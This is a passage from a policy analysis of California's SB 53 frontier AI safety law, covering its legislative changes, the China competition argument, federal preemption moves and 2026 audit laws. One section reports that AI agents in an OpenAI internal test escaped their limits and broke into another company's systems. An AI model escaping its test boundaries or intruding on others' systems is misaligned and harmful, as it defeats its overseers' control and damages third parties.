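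Two Assembly members came close to the subject at the bill's last committee hearing, on 11 September 2025, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Joe Patterson asked how the law would apply to actors outside California who "may not even do business in California". Wiener answered, as he had about SB 1047, that the law applied to any company doing business in the state. His answer did not address actors that do no business in California, such as a Chinese company that sells only in China.

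Nobody at the hearing named China, but Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, worried about "nefarious actors from someplace in the world" whose revenue was below $500 million. Wiener said that he did not want to give start-ups the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that any law had to strike a balance.

San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that the law would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. All five are American, but the article did not examine Chinese developers. If the count was right, the law at first burdened only American companies, as the argument about competition with China assumes.

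### Newsom's signing message

Newsom did not mention China when he signed the bill. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that the law would help the state protect "public safety, cybersecurity, and national security". He credited the working group with a roadmap for balancing innovation and safety, and presented the law as a blueprint for others while the United States had no comprehensive federal policy.

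He also said that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, California should align its law with them so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". OpenAI had made the same complaint to him in August, but linked it to Chinese competition. The law itself lets companies use federal rules in place of SB 53 only for incident reporting.

The California Governor's Office's press release on the signing, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), compares California with other states. It reports that California had 15.7 percent of American AI job postings in 2024 and Texas had 8.8 percent. The closest it comes to the China race argument is a statement by the working group's three leaders, who wanted AI policy to keep "America at the forefront of technology" but did not name a competitor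 or connect the point to any provision of SB 53.

### The compute threshold that Newsom had criticized

Newsom objected in his veto message to regulating models by size and cost, but SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. It replaced the test of a model's cost with a test of the company's revenue, and like SB 1047 it applies whether or not anyone uses a model in a high-risk setting. Newsom did not explain in his signing message why he now found these features acceptable.

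The working group's report partly explains this, since it accepted training compute as a first filter. Legislative staff argued in July that the revenue test answered the report's concern about relying on compute alone. But revenue is no better a measure of a model's danger than compute, and the report had warned against general measures of company size. The July version of the bill also contained a finding that the threshold "captures the current frontier of foundation model development". The committee's amendments deleted that finding but kept the threshold.

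In SB 53's findings, the legislature does acknowledge that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it may then need to act again. Newsom could also have reasonably thought that a crude threshold was tolerable for a disclosure law but not for one with heavy duties and penalties. If so, he objected mainly to what SB 1047 required, and his veto message gave too much weight to which models the bill covered.

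### The recorded reasons for each change

The next table lists the reasons Wiener, legislative staff and trade groups gave for the main changes from SB 1047 or from the July version of SB 53.

| Change | Recorded reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure instead of required tests and safeguards | The working group recommended transparency | Wiener, co-sponsors, committee staff |
| No required shutdown capability | Nobody can shut down open-weight models after release | Committee staff |
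| No audits | There were too few qualified auditors | Committee staff |
| Revenue test | Start-ups should not carry the same burden | Wiener, committee staff |
| Less detail about security | Details could help attackers | California Chamber of Commerce |
| Confidential reports on internal use | Companies need to protect sensitive information | Wiener |
| No protection for contractors who report dangers | Treating them as employees could cause legal confusion | California Chamber of Commerce |
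| Attorney general cannot change who is covered | Major policy decisions belong to the legislature | California Chamber of Commerce |
| No new liability for harm | None found | – |
| Theft of weights reportable only after death or injury | None found | – |
| Single penalty limit of $1 million | None found | – |

Some of these reasons explain only part of the change. The point about open-weight models justifies exempting copies that a developer doesn't control, which SB 1047 had already done, but not dropping the shutdown requirement for copies the developer does control. In July Wiener agreed that developers should at least disclose whether they could shut their models down, but the final law doesn't require this disclosure.

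The shortage of auditors is a reason to delay audits, but the final law doesn't require them at all. Committee staff cited the shortage in July to justify postponing audits until 2030, which they said would give the auditing industry four years to grow. They also argued that the public should not expect companies to assess themselves, any more than a teacher would let students grade their own exams.

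SB 53 applies only to companies that train very large models, which weakens the concern about start-ups. Wiener described the companies above the compute threshold as spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. The July revenue test of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had used in its transparency proposal, would already have excluded most start-ups that crossed that threshold. Neither Wiener nor the committee gave a reason for raising the revenue test to $500 million. The September amendments did add the basic reporting duties for frontier developers with less revenue.

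Wiener announced that SB 53 left out liability but did not defend the choice. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that he ended a social media message about the July amendments with "No liability". Liability had been one of the main complaints about SB 1047, so he probably dropped it to avoid another defeat.

State costs may also have played a part. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the attorney general's Department of Justice wanted eight more staff and about $2 million a year to carry out its role. The September amendments moved incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, but nobody publicly linked the move to this estimate.

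### Disclosure on its merits

Supporters of SB 53 argued that disclosure was the right policy for a technology whose harms were still uncertain. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that transparency requirements were "evidence-generating policy". On this view, incident reports and published risk assessments will show lawmakers which dangers are real, so they can write stricter rules where needed. A law that mandated particular tests in 2025 might have required the wrong ones a year later.

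The Secure AI Project and its allies also described the bill's requirements as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If so, SB 53 would hardly slow American developers. Adam Billen of Encode, another co-sponsor, told the September hearing that the bill's contribution would be to hold companies to their promises, which no law had done before.

Wiener also told Dixon, as he had argued in 2024, that a disaster could provoke a backlash against the industry. That argument supports a stricter law equally well, since a stricter law might be more likely to prevent the disaster.

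The timing supports this side. The working group recommended transparency in June, and Wiener built the July bill around it before the trade associations had responded to the new text. But he already knew from the veto that a bill with SB 1047's duties could fail, so he was not choosing freely between those duties and transparency.

### Industry pressure on the final text

San Francisco Public Press argued that lawmakers had weakened the bill under pressure from AI companies. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told its reporter that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet. When the reporter asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

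Billen gave a similar account at the hearing. He said the last amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others, addressed "good faith concerns about large developers", and brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations.

The California Chamber of Commerce's July letter, printed in the committee's analysis, is better evidence of industry influence, because it is possible to check its requests against the final law. At least four of them match:

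- It objected to describing safety practices "in specific detail", and the final text drops the phrase.
- It wanted companies to use their existing model reports with high-level summaries of their tests, which the law now allows.
- It opposed letting the attorney general redefine who was covered, and the September amendments removed that power.
- It asked for an intent standard for false statements, and the law now excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

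The Chamber did not get some of what it asked for, including coverage based on risk and 60 days to correct violations. It also may not have caused the changes that match its requests, since the governor's office or Anthropic could have asked for the same things.

The Chamber opposed calling contractors "employees" but suggested protecting both groups under a different term. The final law went further and excluded contractors, protecting only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blamed late amendments for narrowing who qualified.

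Removing audits and excluding contractors moved the bill away from the working group's report, which had favored outside evaluation and suggested that whistleblower protection could extend to contractors. The report explains why SB 53 was a disclosure law, but not why it became weaker between July and September. Those cuts most likely came from bargaining with companies and the governor's office, though the record does not show who asked for each one.

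Participants in those negotiations could have raised concerns about China privately. OpenAI had sent Newsom its letter about Chinese competitors less than four weeks before the September amendments, and Newsom's staff took part in the talks. Such concerns could explain the lighter paperwork, but they do not explain the change to the rule on stolen weights well. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on catastrophic risks, told San Francisco Public Press that a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities". A negotiator worried about China would have had good reason to keep that rule, because reporting a theft takes little work and would warn the government that a rival might have an American model.

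## The argument since SB 53 became law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By then the main effort against state AI laws was in Washington, where the Senate had rejected a ban on them in July 2025. That November, Congress considered adding another ban to the annual defense bill. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general who wrote to oppose it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They argued that AI posed serious risks, especially to children, and that states had to be free to respond. In December, President Trump acted without waiting for Congress.

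### Trump's order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He did not name California or China, although most readers would have assumed he meant China. The only state law he cited was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results.

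The order contains no estimate of the American lead or of how much state laws might reduce it. Trump also complained that 50 sets of rules were hard on start-ups and that some states regulated beyond their borders. Andreessen Horowitz had been making the second complaint since 2024.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways.

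| Step in the order | Deadline | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | The department announced it on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in late April |
| Loss of some federal broadband money for states on the list | Conditions due 11 March 2026 | Depends on the list |
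| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
| Proposal for a federal law that overrides conflicting state ones | None | The White House published a framework in March 2026 |

The date of the task force comes from the law firm Baker Botts. Another law firm, Jenner & Block, noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the Commerce Department had missed its deadline.

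Several of these steps could affect SB 53. The Commerce Department had to look for laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and most of what SB 53 requires is disclosure. A federal disclosure standard could displace those requirements. That December, Bonta also opposed an FCC inquiry into overriding state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

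Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, AI computing infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. The infrastructure exemption might protect CalCompute, but none of the three covers a law on catastrophic risk.

### Where the federal suits and bills stand

The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* described SB 53 as "immediately becoming a top target in Washington", but the Justice Department went to court against Colorado first. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the case on 24 April. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first time since the December order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Jenner & Block pointed out that the department's complaint did not discuss the law's effects on other states, the objection Andreessen Horowitz had pressed hardest.

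No federal suit against SB 53 appears to have followed. In November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed the law as in force, but warned that the task force would oppose any stricter California law.

Congress hasn't overridden SB 53 either. In its March 2026 framework, the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that risked stifling innovation, as the law firm Cooley (2026) reported. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed draft House bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." SB 53 closely fits that description. A safety group complained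 that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

If the draft became law, American developers would swap California's duties for federal ones covering much the same subject. They would save the cost of dealing with several states, but anyone who thinks such duties help China would have almost as much reason to object to the draft as to SB 53.

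Trump signed a second order in June, on AI and cybersecurity. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to the most capable models. The order rules out using it to create any mandatory license for AI models.

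The fact sheet again mentions "adversaries" without naming China, but this time it cites them as a reason for the government to do more. It calls for protecting American intellectual property and critical systems from their cyberattacks, which is close to the security version of the argument. The administration left the developers' part of that work voluntary, whereas SB 1047 would have legally required developers to protect model weights. The classified tests do use the federal expertise that OpenAI had said a state would lack.

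### Three states with similar laws

Trump had warned of 50 "discordant" state standards, but the three state laws on frontier safety enacted by July 2026 were largely similar. These were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) said the three shared a template that had "effectively become a national standard". The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, thought the states had probably coordinated on purpose, since the laws use the same scope, definitions and core obligations.

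Unlike SB 53, the Illinois law requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, which is expensive. SB 1047 would have required one too. In practice, the requirement will reach well beyond Illinois, because a developer normally has one set of safety practices for a model it sells everywhere. A company can therefore face heavier duties than California alone would impose, even though the three state laws are fairly consistent. Objecting to those duties is a complaint about how strict the rules are, which a uniform federal law with audits would not resolve.

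CSIS, a Washington think tank that works on security, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the strictest state proposals had failed and that the ones that passed "mirror industrial practice". If that is right, the state laws should add little delay. CSIS suggested that they could be a model for the federal law.

In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that California had no systematic way to check whether companies kept their commitments, so the attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The group also quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

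### California reconsiders audits and shutdowns

The weakness of SB 53's reporting rules became a public issue in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped the limits of an internal test and broken into another company's systems. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

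Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, but the bill required reports only of incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in did. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, said it would also have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, called the veto a mistake and pointed to national security, where "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do about it". He was talking about preparing for danger in general and did not mention a rival country.

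Lofgren and Khanna did not bring up China in their replies either. Both told the site they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna repeated that regulation should be federal and asked for a federal institute to oversee reinforcement learning. Lofgren had warned in 2024 that the American lead over China was not guaranteed, but the article does not quote her repeating this.

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September:

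- SB 813 lets the state give official approval to independent organizations that check AI systems. Using one is voluntary. If a company is later sued over harm caused by its AI, the audit is relevant to its liability but doesn't settle the question. The criteria for approval are due by 1 May 2027.
- AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody outside the register may carry out the audits it covers, and those on it must meet standards of independence.

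Neither law requires developers to get an audit, as Moses pointed out. But the laws could help create more qualified auditors, and the shortage of them was one reason committee staff argued against early audits in 2025.

OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. OpenAI's leaders also called for a stronger SB 53 after the incident. The company's position had changed since August 2025, when it warned Newsom that state rules would benefit Chinese competitors and asked for other ways to comply. Its eventual goal was still federal rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.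 Xinhua reported no argument about China from either side.

On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. Moses wrote that it directed state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, "kill switches" and wider incident reporting. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, included both audits and a shutdown capability. The recommendations were due on 16 November, and the state had not released them by the following day. Moses described the order without mentioning foreign competition.

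Any new duties may take a while to apply, because California bills normally take effect the January after they pass. An earlier date requires a two-thirds vote or some other special route.

In the meantime, Bonta used his existing powers. He opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A company can face such an accusation even when an incident falls below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the law's penalties are only part of a developer's legal risk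 in California.

In November voters elected Wiener to Nancy Pelosi's House seat, so he will soon have to deal with the argument about China in Congress, where politicians use it most. He will join a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI, though as a new member he may not have much say in how, according to Pho (2026) in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*.

### Whether to regulate without China

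Wiener has himself made a point that resembles the China race argument. On 3 September he joined other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down, but he did not support a full pause. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can already download countless open-source models, many of them "developed overseas". He did not name China, but he was saying that a halt in the United States would leave other countries' models in circulation, which is one reason people give for thinking that American rules burden only Americans.

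The legal scholar Cass Sunstein answered a stronger version of that claim the same month in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026). He wrote that many intelligent people believe the United States should not regulate AI unless China does too. He compared this with air pollution. Nobody says that America should have waited for China before passing the Clean Air Act, because Americans breathe cleaner air whatever China does. Greenhouse gases are a harder case because every country's emissions warm the whole planet, but he argued that American cuts still bring Americans benefits that can be weighed against the costs.

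The comparison works well for some of the harms SB 53 addresses. If a company's safety practices stop its model from helping someone attack an American power grid, Americans benefit even if Chinese companies do nothing. But an attacker who can't use the American model might, a few months later, download a Chinese one that is nearly as good. The smaller the gap between the two countries' models, the shorter the delay American safeguards can provide on their own.

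Pollution rules also carry no comparable risk of losing a technological lead to a rival. Someone who accepts Sunstein's point could still oppose a particular AI rule because it slows American companies too much. But they would need to show how large the delay is, and couldn't object simply that China has no matching law.

Chinese companies are regulated too. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, argued that China already had an extensive framework for AI risks while American technology leaders were still asking for one. But as with the Chinese rules of 2023, the existence of a framework doesn't show that a Chinese developer spends as much time complying with it as an American developer spends complying with SB 53.

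### The search for a delay

There appears to be no documented case of a developer postponing a model or leaving California because of SB 53, and no public estimate of what the law costs a frontier developer. The lack of documented cases is stronger evidence against departures than against delays, because outsiders would notice a large company moving its headquarters but would be unlikely to notice legal review holding up a model for ten days.

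Some opponents published figures on the cost of state AI laws. Fortune (2026) ran an article in January under a headline about a regulatory patchwork crushing start-ups and helping China. The article cited industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, and said that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules alone cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. Its main example was a hiring tool that must meet different bias rules in California, Colorado and New York City.

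None of this is about SB 53, because a small business that sells hiring software is not a frontier developer. The $16,000 would be about 0.003 percent of revenue for a company just large enough to have the law's full duties. The 17 percent would matter a great deal if it applied to training frontier models, but the article's example gives no reason to think it does. Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute before SB 53 passed, also called estimates of this kind "notoriously unreliable" and tested whether language models could help.

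Two long studies came out around the law's first anniversary. One was *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. It called the law "a critical first step" and said AI had made "striking advances" since the law passed, in areas from mathematics to coding. It also called for California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that the state hears about serious incidents. The report's summary has no figures on cost, delays or departures, and doesn't mention China.

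We would expect rapid progress if SB 53 caused little delay, but progress might have been even faster without it. Some of the writers also helped design the approach they are judging. Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had worked on Newsom's expert report, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie study, has joined OpenAI.

The other study, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), came from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation. John Bailey compared the laws of California, New York and Illinois and called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His view is a sign that SB 53's approach had support beyond the people who campaigned for it, but he was judging what kind of law makes sense and did not measure what SB 53 cost.

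In February 2026 a watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had broken the law and its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, too soon. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Whether or not OpenAI had complied, the law had not stopped the release. Fortune wrote that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in fines, though that would require more than one violation, because the maximum fine for each is $1 million.

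The case also shows why a smooth first year is weaker evidence than it seems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If companies have done less than the law requires, full compliance might take more time than they have spent so far.

### The gap in 2026

In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies. By July 2026 the German broadcaster DW was describing China as only a few months behind in top-tier AI. The gap may therefore have narrowed, and SB 53 was in force for the last part of that period. But Epoch's estimate was for one company, while DW was describing the whole country, and Chinese developers were already catching up before California had any frontier safety law. Chips, export controls, research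 ideas and spending also changed over the same period, so comparing the two estimates can't isolate the effect of SB 53.

The likely effect is also too small for estimates like these to detect. If the gap were three months and SB 53 had made every American model two weeks late, the gap without the law would have been about three and a half months, and either figure could be called a few months. The actual delay may be shorter than two weeks, since developers can publish the required report on the day they release a model.

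An American company could release a model late without slowing its research. If it finished a model in March and spent two weeks on the safety report before selling it, the American lead in public releases would shrink by two weeks. But the company's engineers could already be using the model to build the next one, so the actual lead might not change. The public figures also leave out anything that Chinese companies have built but not released.

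The best open-weight model could soon stop being a good guide to how advanced Chinese AI is. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in October that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. If so, a widening gap between open-weight and closed models might only mean that Chinese companies had stopped releasing their best models.

Developers' records would be a better test of SB 53 than any ranking of models. A company knows when a model was ready, when it went on sale, and how much of the time in between was spent on work that only the law required. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish those dates.
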